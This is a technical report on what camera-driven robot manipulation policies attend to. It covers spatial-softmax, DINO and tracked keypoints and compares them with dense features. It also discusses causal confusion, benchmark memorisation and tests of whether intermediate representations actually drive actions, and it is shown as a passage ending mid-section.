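# What vision-based robot policies attend to, and whether their intermediate representations reflect their decisions

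## What a camera-driven robot policy is, and what would count as explaining it

A visuomotor policy is a learned function that turns camera images into robot movements. Many times a second, it takes in an image of the scene and outputs motor commands. It usually also receives the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper (its proprioception), and sometimes a written instruction. Engineers train the function on recorded examples, mostly of people steering the robot by hand, instead of writing rules for finding the object or planning the reach. The result is a neural network whose individual numbers have no assigned roles.

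An engineer who watches such a robot set a cup on a plate therefore cannot tell whether the cup's position in the image guided the arm, or whether the arm would have made the same motion over an empty table. Some policies produce a readable intermediate output before the action, such as a point on the image or a line of text, and researchers also draw heat maps meant to show which parts of the image a policy attends to. Discussions of these outputs and heat maps easily conflate four claims: that the policy succeeds, that some information is present inside it, that the policy uses this information to choose its action, and that the output or heat map shows this use correctly. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the next.

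One example recurs in this report. A robot arm stands over a table with a red cup, a blue cup and a plate, and it has been told to put the red cup on the plate. The blue cup should matter only as an obstacle to avoid.

### From image to movement

The policy begins with a grid of colour values. The two-armed robot in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) has four webcams, each supplying images of 480 by 640 pixels; many simulated experiments use much smaller images. A visual encoder, itself a neural network, converts the pixels into numbers that the rest of the policy can use. These may be dense features, meaning a vector for each of many image patches or one long vector pooled from them. Or they may be keypoints, a handful of coordinates that are each supposed to mark one part of the scene, such as the rim of the red cup. Either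 kind of output is an intermediate representation, and a policy can have several in a row.

The action-producing part takes that representation, the proprioception and any instruction as input. It often outputs seven numbers per time step: three to shift the hand, three to rotate it and one for the gripper. Because proprioception shows how far the arm is through a familiar motion, a policy could in principle replay a memorised reach with little use of the camera.

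### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these policies learn by imitation. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, the network trains on records of what the robot sensed and what the human operator did next, and learns to predict the operator's action from the sensor data. Small mistakes can compound in a way they don't in photo classification. A slightly wrong movement leads to a slightly unfamiliar view, which makes a worse movement more likely, and the robot drifts away from anything in its training data.

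Zhao and colleagues reduced this drift by having the policy predict a chunk of the next k actions, which cuts the number of decisions in a task by a factor of k. Their method, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), maps the camera images and current joint positions to a sequence of target joint positions. During training, an extra network summarises the variation between human demonstrations in a "style" variable, which the policy sets to zero at run time. ACT can predict a new chunk at every step and average the overlapping predictions for the same moment, which smooths the motion. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, ACT inserted a battery and opened a small condiment cup in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts.

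Another difficulty arises when people solve the same scene in different ways. If half the demonstrators pass to the left of the blue cup and half to the right, a network that predicts the average drives straight into it. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced a remedy that many later systems share. The policy starts with an action sequence made of random noise. A network uses the visual features and the robot's pose to estimate the noise, and the policy removes some of it, repeating both steps until the sequence is clean. Different starting noise can lead to different valid motions. Flow matching works similarly, but the network predicts a velocity v, and the policy updates the noisy chunk A in small steps, A ← A + δv, until the robot can execute it.

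Vision-language-action models (VLAs) build on a network already trained on images and text, and they take a written instruction as input. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. In the first, used by OpenVLA, the model outputs actions as a sequence of discrete symbols, one at a time, much as a language model outputs words. In the second, used by π0 and π0.5, a separate network called the action expert takes the vision-language model's internal state as input and generates a continuous chunk of actions by flow matching. Both kinds are transformers, networks that process their input as a sequence of slots called tokens. In *π0* (2024), a token may hold a piece of text, an image patch or a robot action.

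### What the standard tests measure

Many of the numbers in this field come from two simulated test suites, robomimic and LIBERO. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) released robomimic with five simulated tasks. The robot lifts a cube (Lift), moves a drinks can between bins (Can), fits a square nut over a rod (Square), passes a hammer from one arm to another (Transport), or assembles a small frame and hangs a wrench on it (Tool Hang). One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each task, and six operators of mixed skill together gave 300 of each task except Tool Hang. With the experienced operator's data, the best policy using camera images succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts at Can and 82 per cent at Square, compared with 100 and 84 per cent for policies given the true object positions. So the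 images carry enough information for these tasks, and the policy extracts enough of it, but these results don't show which parts of the image it relies on.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, assembled 130 tasks, each with an instruction and 50 human demonstrations, to study robots that learn one task after another. VLA researchers now mostly use it as a general benchmark. Three suites of ten tasks each vary the spatial arrangement, the objects and the goal, respectively, and a fourth suite of 100 tasks mixes them. LIBERO-Spatial resembles the cup example: the table holds two identical bowls in different places, and the robot must put the right one on a plate. The simulator records success when a logical condition such as On(bowl, plate) becomes true, and that condition depends only on the final state of the objects.

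In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a further weakness of LIBERO. Each test task keeps the instruction, background, objects and goal of its training task and only slightly changes the starting positions. When they removed the bottle that a policy was supposed to fetch, the arm still closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the motion hardly changed. They conclude that scores above 90 per cent mostly reflect memorisation. That is a strong conclusion, and the size of the drop depends heavily on what the experimenter alters. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy that scored 96.75 per cent on LIBERO still reached 80.03 per cent across 10,030 altered versions of the tasks. It is hard to dispute, though, that LIBERO's test tasks closely resemble its training tasks. *APT* (2026) reports 96.1 per cent for its own policy and adds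 that LIBERO mainly measures performance on scenes like those in training.

### How a good imitator can rely on the wrong thing

Memorised positions are one case of a wider problem that de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) identified in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, two networks learn to drive by copying a human. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. In the recordings, the light predicts the human's braking very well, so the first network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. On the road, the light stays off until the network itself brakes, so the rule gives it no cue to start braking. The second network drives better even though it has less information.

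The cue misleads the imitator because it is an effect of the expert's actions and stays correlated with them only while the expert is in control. Held-out recordings cannot reveal the problem, since the expert was in control there too. De Haan and colleagues showed this in the Atari game Pong by printing the previous action as a small number in a corner of the screen. The policy that saw the number predicted held-out expert moves better than one that did not, but it played worse. They also reprint driving results from Wang and colleagues, who gave one of two otherwise identical policies the car's recent trajectory. That policy had lower prediction error on recorded data (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989) but averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

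It is unclear how common this is in robot arms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that the 2019 method had been shown only in simplified environments with the misleading cue added on purpose, but argues that the previous action is a widespread cue of this type. The robomimic results are mixed. Policies with a memory of past observations did better, sometimes by a wide margin. But when Mandlekar and colleagues added joint readings and velocities to the input, success fell by 49 to 88 per cent in relative terms for policies given true object positions, and by 2 to 29 per cent for policies given images. They suspect the policies overfit to unneeded inputs. This resembles causal confusion, but they did not test for that.

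In VLAs, the misleading cue often takes the place of the instruction. Suppose the camera sat a little to the left in every demonstration with the red cup and a little to the right in every demonstration with the blue cup. A policy could then tell which cup to fetch from the viewpoint alone. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) calls this a visual shortcut, in which the policy acts on an irrelevant cue Z that is correlated with the task T in training, instead of acting on T. The test is to give the red-cup instruction from the blue-cup viewpoint, and vice versa. In the paper's two-task version of LIBERO-Spatial, some models followed the viewpoint, but SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0, showed no such shortcut after training on the same data, so the demonstrations alone do not determine which cue a policy will learn.

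### Three meanings of "attends to"

The statement that a policy attends to the red cup can mean three different things.

Saying that a policy "attends to" an object may refer to its attention weights. In a transformer, each token gathers information from other tokens as a weighted average. If the action tokens put a high weight on the image patches showing a red cup, they take a lot of information from those patches, but later layers may still discard it.

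Saying that a policy attends to the red cup may mean that its predicted action is sensitive to the cup, so that altering the cup's pixels changes the action. By this standard, the policy can also attend to the blue cup, if the arm swerves to avoid it, or to the camera angle.

Or it may mean that the policy uses the red cup as its target, so that the cup's current position determines the arm's destination. In that case, moving the cup should change where the arm goes.

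Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that a policy can attend to the requested object without reaching for it. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object on the table without changing the instruction. In π0.5, attention from the words naming the requested object followed it to its new position. Yet the gripper first closed on that object in only 42 of 200 rollouts (attempts with the policy in control throughout), and it usually went to where the object had been in training.

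They then blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction can reach the action. In the image route, image tokens attend to the instruction and action tokens attend to the image tokens. In the direct route, action tokens attend to the instruction itself. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object 29 times in 200. It reached the object 64 times with the direct route blocked and never with the image route blocked. Although blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches, the action tokens' attention to the moved object's patches barely changed, so a heat map of those weights would not have shown the improvement.

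The fall to zero is weaker evidence than the rise from 29 to 64, because cutting connections can simply damage a network. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which disrupting the exchange between image and text also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Damage does not easily explain the rise. In the original scenes, the policy also still reached the object in 199 of 200 rollouts with its direct route blocked. The object in those scenes is in its memorised place, so success there does not show whether the policy relied on memory or on what it saw.

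### Two questions for any intermediate value

Let z be a value the policy computes between image and action, such as a keypoint, a box, or a sentence of reasoning. Let I be the image, and write the action as a = f(z, I), with proprioception and instruction held constant. Normally z comes from the image, so the image can influence the action through z (the mediated effect) or without passing through z (the direct effect). Two experiments separate these effects.

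1. Replace z with another value z′ and keep the image. Does the action change in the way z's stated meaning predicts?
2. Keep z and replace the image with another, I′. Does the action stay put?

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that is merely useful from reasoning that is faithful to the process behind the action, and states both requirements for a driving model. If someone overwrites the model's written decision "lane keeping" with "turn right", the planned path must turn right, and the camera view must have no remaining way to restore the old path. *CT-VAM* (2026) applies a graded version of the second requirement to instructions instead of images. It treats an internal task code as sufficient for control to the extent that the raw instruction has no further influence on the next action once the code is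 known.

Suppose z is a keypoint that supposedly marks the red cup, at pixel (210, 300), and the blue cup is at (400, 300). We then replace z with the blue cup's coordinates without changing the image. If the policy uses z to locate the cup it reaches for, the arm will move toward the blue cup. If the arm still moves toward the red cup, z accompanies the policy's choice but doesn't influence it. If the arm moves in some third direction, z influences the movement, but not in the way its label implies.

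Next, we freeze z at (210, 300) and slide the red cup across the table. If all the policy's visual information passes through z, the arm will reach for the cup's old position and the grasp will fail, which is the result we want. If the arm still finds the cup, the policy is getting the cup's position by another path, perhaps from a wrist camera or from dense features that run alongside the keypoint.

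A policy that replays a memorised motion would also pass the second experiment, because its actions don't change when the image changes. But its actions wouldn't change if someone edited z either, so only the two results together indicate that z carries the decision.

Many real policies will fall in between, with z and the rest of the image each pulling on the arm. The total change in the action then splits exactly into two parts:

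f(z′, I′) − f(z, I) = [f(z′, I) − f(z, I)] + [f(z′, I′) − f(z′, I)]

The first bracket is the mediated effect with the old image, and the second is the direct effect with the new z. In a neural network, the direct effect may depend on whether the experimenter holds z at its old or new value, so anyone reporting that "80 per cent of the effect passes through the keypoint" needs to specify which value they used.

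Editing the keypoint also has practical problems. The policy was never trained on keypoints that contradict the image, so an odd response may reflect the unfamiliar input more than how the policy normally works. Plausible edits, such as moving the point from one cup to the other, are safer than moving it to a bare corner of the table. The policy also recomputes z from each new image, so unless the experimenter overwrites z at every step, the arm may drift back to the red cup even though the keypoint is steering it.

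## How images are reduced to keypoint coordinates

In the cup example, the keypoint marked the red cup by assumption. A real policy needs a procedure to turn the image into coordinates, and that procedure limits what the coordinates can mean. Engineers can label points by hand, but the methods below find them automatically. The oldest and most widely copied of these is spatial softmax, a layer that turns each channel of a neural network's visual features into one image position.

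### Spatial softmax, step by step

*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) introduced the keypoint layer in a policy that controlled one arm of a PR2 robot 20 times a second, using images from a single colour camera. Each image first goes through three convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters over their input and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The third layer has 32 filters, so it outputs 32 response maps, or channels, each a 109 by 109 grid of numbers. One channel might respond to the rim of a red cup and another to the robot's fingertips.

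Image classifiers often shrink such maps by pooling, which keeps the strength of a response and discards its position, since a photo of a cup shows a cup wherever the cup is. A robot needs the position. Write a_cij for the response of channel c at row i and column j. Spatial softmax first converts the responses of a channel into positive weights that add up to 1:

s_cij = exp(a_cij / α) / Σ_i′j′ exp(a_ci′j′ / α)

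It then averages the positions of all locations, using these weights:

f_cx = Σ_ij s_cij x_ij and f_cy = Σ_ij s_cij y_ij

Here (x_ij, y_ij) is the position of location (i, j) in the image. In *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), both coordinates run from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other. The pair (f_cx, f_cy) is the channel's keypoint. In the PR2 policy, 32 keypoints, or 64 numbers, replace the 380,192 numbers in the response maps.

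The temperature α controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the strongest response. Levine and colleagues used no such parameter, which is equivalent to α = 1. Finn, Tan and colleagues added it in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning* (2015) and let the network learn its value. The temperature matters a lot on a large map because every location with a response of zero still adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. If one location responds to the red cup and the other 11,880 have a response of zero, the cup's location needs a response of about 12.3 to get 95 per cent of the weight with α = 1, but only 1.23 with α = 0.1. If the cup's location gets half the weight, the keypoint lands halfway between the cup and the centre of the image.

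It would seem simpler to take the position of the strongest response. But that position stays the same when the responses change slightly, so gradient-based training would have nothing to work with. The weighted average changes smoothly:

∂f_cx / ∂a_cij = s_cij (x_ij − f_cx) / α

If moving a keypoint to the left would reduce the training error, training strengthens the responses to the left of its current position and weakens those to the right.

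The PR2 policy combines the 64 keypoint coordinates with the arm's joint angles, the hand's pose and the velocities of both, and two small layers turn these inputs into torques for the seven joints. This design is a coordinate bottleneck, because visual information reaches the layers that produce actions only as a small set of coordinates. If an experimenter freezes all 32 keypoints, the direct effect of the image is zero by construction. Freezing a single keypoint does not guarantee this. If the experimenter freezes only the keypoint on the red cup and then moves the cup, the other 31 may still encode its new position.

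Later policies often apply spatial softmax to much coarser maps. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a standard image network reduces an 84-by-84-pixel image to a 3-by-3 grid with 512 channels, and spatial softmax reduces this to 64 numbers. On such a grid, averaging is needed to represent positions between columns. If the three columns are at x = −1, 0 and 1, a cup at x = −0.6 can be represented, for example, by a weight of 0.6 on the left column and 0.4 on the middle one.

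### Averages that fall between objects

The same averaging causes trouble when a channel responds to two things. Suppose the red cup is at x = −0.6 and the blue cup at x = 0.6, and a channel puts a weight of 0.7 on the red cup and 0.3 on the blue one. The output is

0.7 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.24,

which is a spot on the bare table between the cups. If someone slides the blue cup to x = 0.2, the keypoint moves to −0.36, although the red cup has not moved. A lower temperature helps. At a quarter of the original α, and counting only these two locations, the weights become 0.97 and 0.03 and the output is −0.56. Levine and colleagues credit this suppression of weaker responses with part of their policies' tolerance for clutter. It works less well the more the second object resembles the first, because the two responses are then nearly equal.

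Different heat maps can also produce the same coordinate, because each channel's thousands of weights are reduced to two numbers. A single sharp response at x = −0.24 gives the same output as the two cups, and so do two equal responses at −0.6 and 0.12.

The policy can still reach the red cup accurately, even though this keypoint lies on no object. Suppose a second channel responds only to the blue cup and outputs 0.6. As long as the 70/30 split stays constant, the action-producing part can work out the red cup's position from the two numbers: (−0.24 − 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.7 = −0.6. An engineer who saw only the first keypoint drawn on the camera image would wrongly conclude that the policy could not locate the cup.

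### Missing objects

The weights add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so the layer always returns a coordinate. If the red cup is gone and the channel's responses drop to zero everywhere, all locations get equal weight and the output is (0, 0), the centre of the image. A cup in the centre gives the same output. If faint responses remain elsewhere, the keypoint shifts towards them, and Finn and colleagues report that the strongest response appears in unpredictable places when something hides the feature. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes every feature is always present and appears only once, which they call a drastic simplification.

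Finn and colleagues worked around the problem by checking for feature presence. They added up the weight in a 3-by-3 window around the keypoint. If the total was below 0.95, they treated the feature as absent and used a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a prediction of motion, to estimate where the point should be. This check would also flag the keypoint at −0.24, since hardly any of its weight lies nearby. They also recorded the goal scene for two seconds and discarded every keypoint that was not present throughout. Their robot pushed a toy block across a table to within 0.9 cm of the goal on average. Without the discarding step, the controller became unstable and did not learn the task.

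A policy can also receive more than coordinates. In *Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026), each "particle" has a position, a size, a depth, a transparency value and a vector describing the appearance of its surroundings. The transparency value can mark a particle as invisible, which coordinates alone cannot do. But the appearance vector also carries visual information, so a policy that receives whole particles no longer has a coordinate bottleneck.

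### What decides where a learned point sits

Spatial softmax outputs two coordinates per channel, and training determines which part of the scene they follow. In the PR2 experiments, Levine and colleagues first trained the visual layers to predict the target object's 3D pose from 1,000 images, then trained the whole policy to output motor torques. After the second stage, more keypoints lay on the target and the arm, and fewer on the background. Policies that kept the visual layers from the first stage did worse. At the training positions, they screwed on a bottle cap in 55.6 per cent of attempts, against 88.9 per cent for the fully trained policy, and put a block into a shape-sorting cube in 70.4 per cent, against 96.3 per cent. Both kinds of policy had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training. The second stage may have helped by making the keypoints more precise as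 well as by moving them to better places, since many of these tasks tolerate errors of only a few millimetres.

Finn and colleagues trained their keypoint network without using any actions. The network is an autoencoder, which learns by compressing an image and reconstructing it. It reconstructed a small grey version of the camera image from the keypoints alone, and training penalized points whose velocity changed abruptly. Many of the resulting points followed objects that moved during data collection. The coordinates of others changed with lighting and camera exposure, because encoding brightness also reduced the reconstruction error.

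Cramer, Reiher and Trimpe (2024), in *Tracking Object Positions in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often autoencoder keypoints follow real objects. A keypoint on the edge of a cube is as useful as one at its centre, so they first fitted a fixed correction ẑ = Az + b that removes most of the offset between a keypoint z and the object's true position. They then summed the squared distances between the corrected keypoint and the true position over a whole trajectory, and counted an object as tracked if its best keypoint had an error below a threshold. In 24 training runs on a simulated task where a robot pushes a cube to a target, the widely used KeyNet autoencoder tracked an average of 68 per cent of the three relevant objects, which were the cube, the target and the tip of the arm. It tracked the tip in only 17 per cent of runs. The average rose to 99 per cent after the researchers let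 the network store a fixed background and learn how large an area each keypoint influences, and added a penalty for sudden changes in velocity.

Results differed between random seeds of the same network, so a design that works once may fail when retrained. An autoencoder modeled on Finn and colleagues' design tracked neither the cube nor the target in this study, even though the original had worked on a real robot. Cramer and colleagues also trained control policies on the keypoints, and the policies largely did better when the keypoints tracked the objects better. In one exception, a network often missed the arm's tip but found the target. It did poorly when the keypoints were the policy's only input, but outperformed a rival network once the policy also received the tip's measured position and velocity. These proprioceptive measurements supplied the information the keypoints lacked, so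 the policy's success alone would not have revealed that the keypoints missed the arm.

A coordinate pair also carries no label, so only its channel identifies what the point refers to. When Chen and colleagues randomly shuffled the channels during training and use, keeping each (x, y) pair intact, average success on three robomimic tasks fell from about 90 to 33 per cent, and success on the Can task fell to 2.3 per cent. The policies evidently relied on each channel keeping the same role from one image to the next, though that role need not correspond to anything a person would name.

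### DVK: points from clusters of image features

A different approach is to fix what each point refers to before the policy learns any actions. In *Generalizable Imitation Learning Through Pre-Trained Representations*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2023) do this with a method called DVK (short for DINO ViT Keypoints). It uses DINO, a vision transformer that learned from a large set of images without labels. DINO outputs one feature vector per image patch. Patches that show similar parts of objects tend to get similar vectors, so the vectors for two mug handles are similar even if the mugs differ in colour.

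1. DINO computes patch vectors for all images in the demonstrations. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts them into M = 100 groups of similar vectors, ignoring where in the image each patch was.
2. Each image votes for the groups that DINO's own attention marks as prominent in it. DVK keeps the m = 50 groups with the most votes and stores the average vector f_k of each.
3. For every new camera image, DVK finds the patch whose vector h_ij is most similar to f_k and outputs its position: (x_k, y_k) = argmax_ij cos(f_k, h_ij).

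(The paper prints argmin in the last formula, which would select the least similar patch. Its text describes the closest one.)

The 50 positions are the only information from the image that the policy receives, and its only other input is the position and rotation of the robot's hand. DINO, the clustering and the vote determine where the points are, and the researchers choose how many to keep. The action loss determines only how the policy uses them. In the example images, points follow handles, tips and edges of objects, but also parts of the gripper and a corner of the table.

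Because DVK picks one patch per point, it doesn't average the positions of two cups, but it can jump from one cup to the other. A point that follows handles has trouble telling the red cup from the blue one because of the same similarity between handles that lets DVK cope with new mugs. If no patch shows the part a point is tracking, DVK still returns the position of the most similar patch.

Chang and colleagues tested DVK in simulation on grasping and lifting scanned household objects. In one test, policies trained on three mugs, with 60 demonstrations each, had to lift a fourth by its handle. DVK succeeded in 45.7 per cent of attempts, averaged over the four choices of test mug. The next best policy, which used spatial softmax and learned its visual features from scratch, succeeded in 31.2 per cent. On the training mugs, DVK succeeded in 60.6 per cent of attempts, well below the 71.3 per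 cent for a policy with a memory that applied spatial softmax to frozen DINO features. In a harder test, policies trained on a mug, a pan and a screwdriver had to lift 21 other objects, and DVK's lead shrank to 3.3 percentage points (28.2 against 24.9 per cent).

Fixing the keypoints in advance seems to reduce accuracy somewhat on familiar objects and improve it on similar but unfamiliar ones. The keypoint method may not be the only cause of the improvement, because DVK's features come from a vision transformer, while the policies with spatial softmax used a convolutional network.

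### ATK: tracked points selected by action prediction

DVK keeps the same kinds of points whether the robot has to lift a mug or push it aside. *ATK* (automatic task-driven keypoint selection; Zhang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) instead selects points to suit the task. Its training has three stages.

It starts from one image that shows everything relevant to the task, and scatters candidate points over it at random. A pretrained tracker then finds each candidate in the first image of every demonstration and follows it through the rest. This yields a list K of positions for every time step. Finally, ATK trains a policy and a mask together. The mask m holds a 1 or a 0 for each candidate, drawn with a learned probability, and multiplying it with the positions removes the candidates that have a 0. Training minimises

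L = −log π(a | m ⊙ K) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the policy π gives a high probability to the expert's action a, using only the points that remain. The second adds a penalty λ for every point kept. ATK therefore keeps a point if it improves the prediction by more than λ, which also removes many points that the tracker follows badly. Dropping or keeping a point is a choice between 0 and 1, which has no gradient, so ATK uses a softened version of the choice to compute the updates.

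The expert can be a person or a simulated policy that knows the exact state of the scene. In the second case, ATK is a form of distillation in which a policy restricted to tracked points learns to reproduce the actions of one with better information. At the start of each real attempt, ATK finds the best match in the new scene for every selected point, and the tracker then follows the matched points.

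Candidate points are sampled at random, the action loss determines which are kept, and the tracker determines their coordinates at every moment. The loss can therefore discard a point, but unlike the autoencoder's training, it cannot make the point's coordinates encode brightness. In the training objective, the policy's only inputs are the selected points. The policies it was compared with also received six joint readings and the gripper state, and it is unclear whether the keypoint policy did.

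The comparison most relevant to the selection step keeps keypoints as the input and changes how they are chosen. Each cell in the table shows the success rate over 20 attempts on a real robot in a miniature kitchen, with only the object positions varied.

| Points given to the policy | Hanging a blanket | Folding a towel | Grape into oven | Filling a pan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by ATK | 85% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
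| Selected by GPT-4 from an image and the task description | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All candidates | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Random choice, same number as ATK | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 85 and 60 per cent for the blanket correspond to 17 and 12 successes, a gap that chance could produce. Chance is a less likely explanation for the zeros. The policies given all candidates had every point that ATK selected and still almost always failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to redundant points that vary a lot between scenes. So the input included the grape's position, but the policies could not use it reliably.

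ATK's main weakness is its tracker. In the simulated tests, its success rate is identical to three decimals whether or not the background, lighting and surrounding objects change. This suggests that the simulated points did not depend on the rendered image, so these tests provide little evidence about tracking. On the real robot, a policy trained in simulation picked up a piece of sushi in 85 per cent of attempts when only object positions varied, but in 45 per cent with a new background, added objects and coloured light. Moving the camera also shifts the coordinates, unless the engineer knows the new camera position and projects the points back into the original view.

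### What each kind of coordinate guarantees

The output of a spatial softmax is only guaranteed to be the weighted average position of a channel's responses. If the layer learns only from the action loss, its output is best understood as coordinates that helped lower that loss. The point may fall on the red cup, and many points in the PR2 policies did fall on relevant objects, but researchers have to check this for each trained network. A presence check like that of Finn and colleagues can also confirm that the channel responded to one place, but not what it responded to.

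Each DVK keypoint always marks a real patch in the current image, the one most similar to a stored group of patches. While the object is in view, this will often be a recognisable part such as a handle. Training the policy cannot change what the stored group refers to, so the keypoint means the same thing from one policy to the next. However, any of the 50 keypoints may have no effect on the policy's actions, and the method does not show which ones do.

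In ATK, each coordinate refers to a particular spot that a person can find in the starting image, as long as the tracker keeps following it. The loss includes a penalty for each selected point, so training tends to drop points that the policy ignores. Selection is therefore some evidence that the policy uses a point, but only for predicting the expert's actions in the training data. A point on the gripper can be selected because, like proprioception, it lets a policy replay a memorised reach.

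## Keypoint coordinates compared with dense image features

A policy that receives only a few coordinates has fewer irrelevant details to learn from than one that receives the full output of its visual encoder, but it also loses whatever the coordinates leave out, such as whether a cup has tipped over. Several research groups have measured this trade-off by training policies that differ mainly in how the encoder's output reaches the part that produces actions. They mostly report success rates, which are only sometimes evidence of what information a policy uses.

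### Four ways to pool the same features

Chen and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, together with the policy on robomimic's Lift, Can and Square tasks, starting from random weights. They varied only how they processed the network's final 3-by-3 grid with 512 channels. Spatial softmax turns the grid into the coordinates of 32 points, presumably after an extra layer merges the 512 channels into 32. Average pooling keeps the mean response of each channel, and max pooling keeps the strongest. The fourth version skips pooling and keeps all 4,608 responses.

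Each version supplied input to a diffusion policy, a flow-matching policy and a MeanFlow policy. MeanFlow is a variant of flow matching that learns the average velocity over the whole path from noise to action, so it needs only one step. The table gives success rates in per cent. The "Average" column covers the three tasks and three policies, and the last column shows a separate test on the harder Tool Hang task with small images.

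| Pooling | Numbers passed on | Diffusion | Flow matching | MeanFlow | Average | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial softmax | 64 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 4.7 |
| Average pooling | 512 | 70.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 81.1 | 7.3 |
| Max pooling | 512 | 68.4 | 75.1 | 72.2 | 71.9 | 8.0 |
| No pooling | 4,608 | 68.2 | 78.2 | 65.8 | 70.7 | 8.7 |

On the three easier tasks, keypoint coordinates did best with every kind of policy. They led average pooling by an average of 8.9 percentage points, but most of that came from the diffusion policy, where the lead was 18.8 points, compared with 5.2 for MeanFlow and 2.7 for flow matching.

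The version without pooling has the lowest average, even though a network could in principle compute all three pooled outputs from its 4,608 numbers. This is probably because the part of the policy that produces actions has to learn which of those numbers matter from a limited set of demonstrations. The ATK policies that received every candidate point failed in a similar way.

Average pooling's 81.1 per cent looks surprisingly high, because averaging ought to discard an object's position. The explanation may be that each grid cell covers so much of the image. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ResNet-18, with a 76-pixel image, a cell in the last grid can theoretically draw on a region 435 pixels wide, which is more than the whole image. A channel can therefore learn to respond strongly when the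 can is on the left and weakly when it is on the right, so that its average strength encodes the position. The word "keypoint" is also less apt for such a network, because if every cell can draw on the whole image, a high weight on the left column need not mean that the channel found anything on the left.

### Saliency maps and shuffled channels

Chen and colleagues also present saliency maps, which mark the image regions that most influence the predicted action. With spatial softmax, these regions are compact and lie mostly on the object and the gripper, while the other pooling methods give more diffuse maps. The paper shows only example images and does not measure what share of the saliency falls on the object across many images. Saliency maps may also be unreliable, as the next section explains.

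In the channel-shuffling test, success averaged 33 per cent after shuffling but varied widely by task: 69.0 per cent on Lift, 27.7 on Square and 2.3 on Can. Chen and colleagues take the remaining success as a sign that the coordinates carry useful spatial information even without their order. That is possible, because an unordered set of points still shows where most of the points are. The encoder was also trained with shuffling, so it could have learned to put all 32 points on the cube, which would make their order irrelevant.

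However, policies of this kind usually also receive proprioception, which the shuffling leaves intact. If these policies did, one could learn a typical reach on Lift, follow it using the arm's own readings, and succeed whenever the cube lies close enough to its usual place. The 69 per cent would then be no evidence about the coordinates. Two controls could settle this, but the paper reports neither. One is a policy trained on proprioception alone, and the other is the shuffled policy given coordinates from a different scene at test time. If either still lifted the cube in about 69 per cent of attempts, the shuffled coordinates would have contributed little or nothing.

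Because the shuffling was also active during training, the test mainly measures how well a policy can learn from unlabelled points. It is only indirect evidence of how the ordinary policy uses labelled ones.

### A task that needs finer positions

On Tool Hang, the ranking of the four pooling options reverses, with no pooling first and spatial softmax last. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the 3-by-3 grid, which they consider too coarse for precise alignment. The reversal is weak evidence. If each rate comes from 150 attempts, as in the paper's main comparison, 4.7 and 8.7 per cent are 7 and 13 successes, a gap that chance could easily produce.

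There is better evidence that finer coordinates help. Applying spatial softmax to the grids from several stages of the network, including earlier, less compressed ones, raised success to 11.3 per cent with 384 numbers. The full method, PRISM, adds an attention layer that uses the coordinates from the last stage to weight those from earlier stages. Across two kinds of policy, PRISM succeeded in 40 of 300 attempts, compared with 15 for ordinary spatial softmax. PRISM still has a coordinate bottleneck, since only coordinates enter the attention layer. But the layer mixes them into a vector that can't be drawn on the camera image, so the design gives up some readability for precision.

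A sharper image helps as well. With one camera at 240 by 240 pixels, ordinary spatial softmax reached 16 to 22 per cent on Tool Hang, depending on the policy type, and PRISM reached 30 to 42 per cent. On two real-robot tasks that need less precision, the encoders did equally well, with both reaching 70 per cent at stacking a cube and 80 per cent at picking up a key. The problem in Tool Hang therefore seems to be the coarse grid from which the coordinates come, more than the use of coordinates itself.

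### Averaging what patches contain

All these policies ran in scenes that resembled their training data. In *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) report that spatial softmax performs poorly when the lighting or the tabletop changes, and they propose a different way to pool dense features, abbreviated AFA.

AFA starts from a pretrained encoder whose weights stay fixed. With a vision transformer, the patch vectors form the rows of a matrix F. AFA adds a learned vector q, called the query, and two learned matrices, W_K and W_V:

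AFA(q, F) = softmax(q (F W_K)ᵀ / √d_k) F W_V

1. W_K converts each patch vector into a "key" of length d_k.
2. The dot product of q with a key, divided by √d_k, is the patch's score. It is high when the patch contains the kind of thing the query has come to match.
3. The softmax converts the scores into weights, as in spatial softmax.
4. W_V transforms the patch vectors, and the output is their weighted average.

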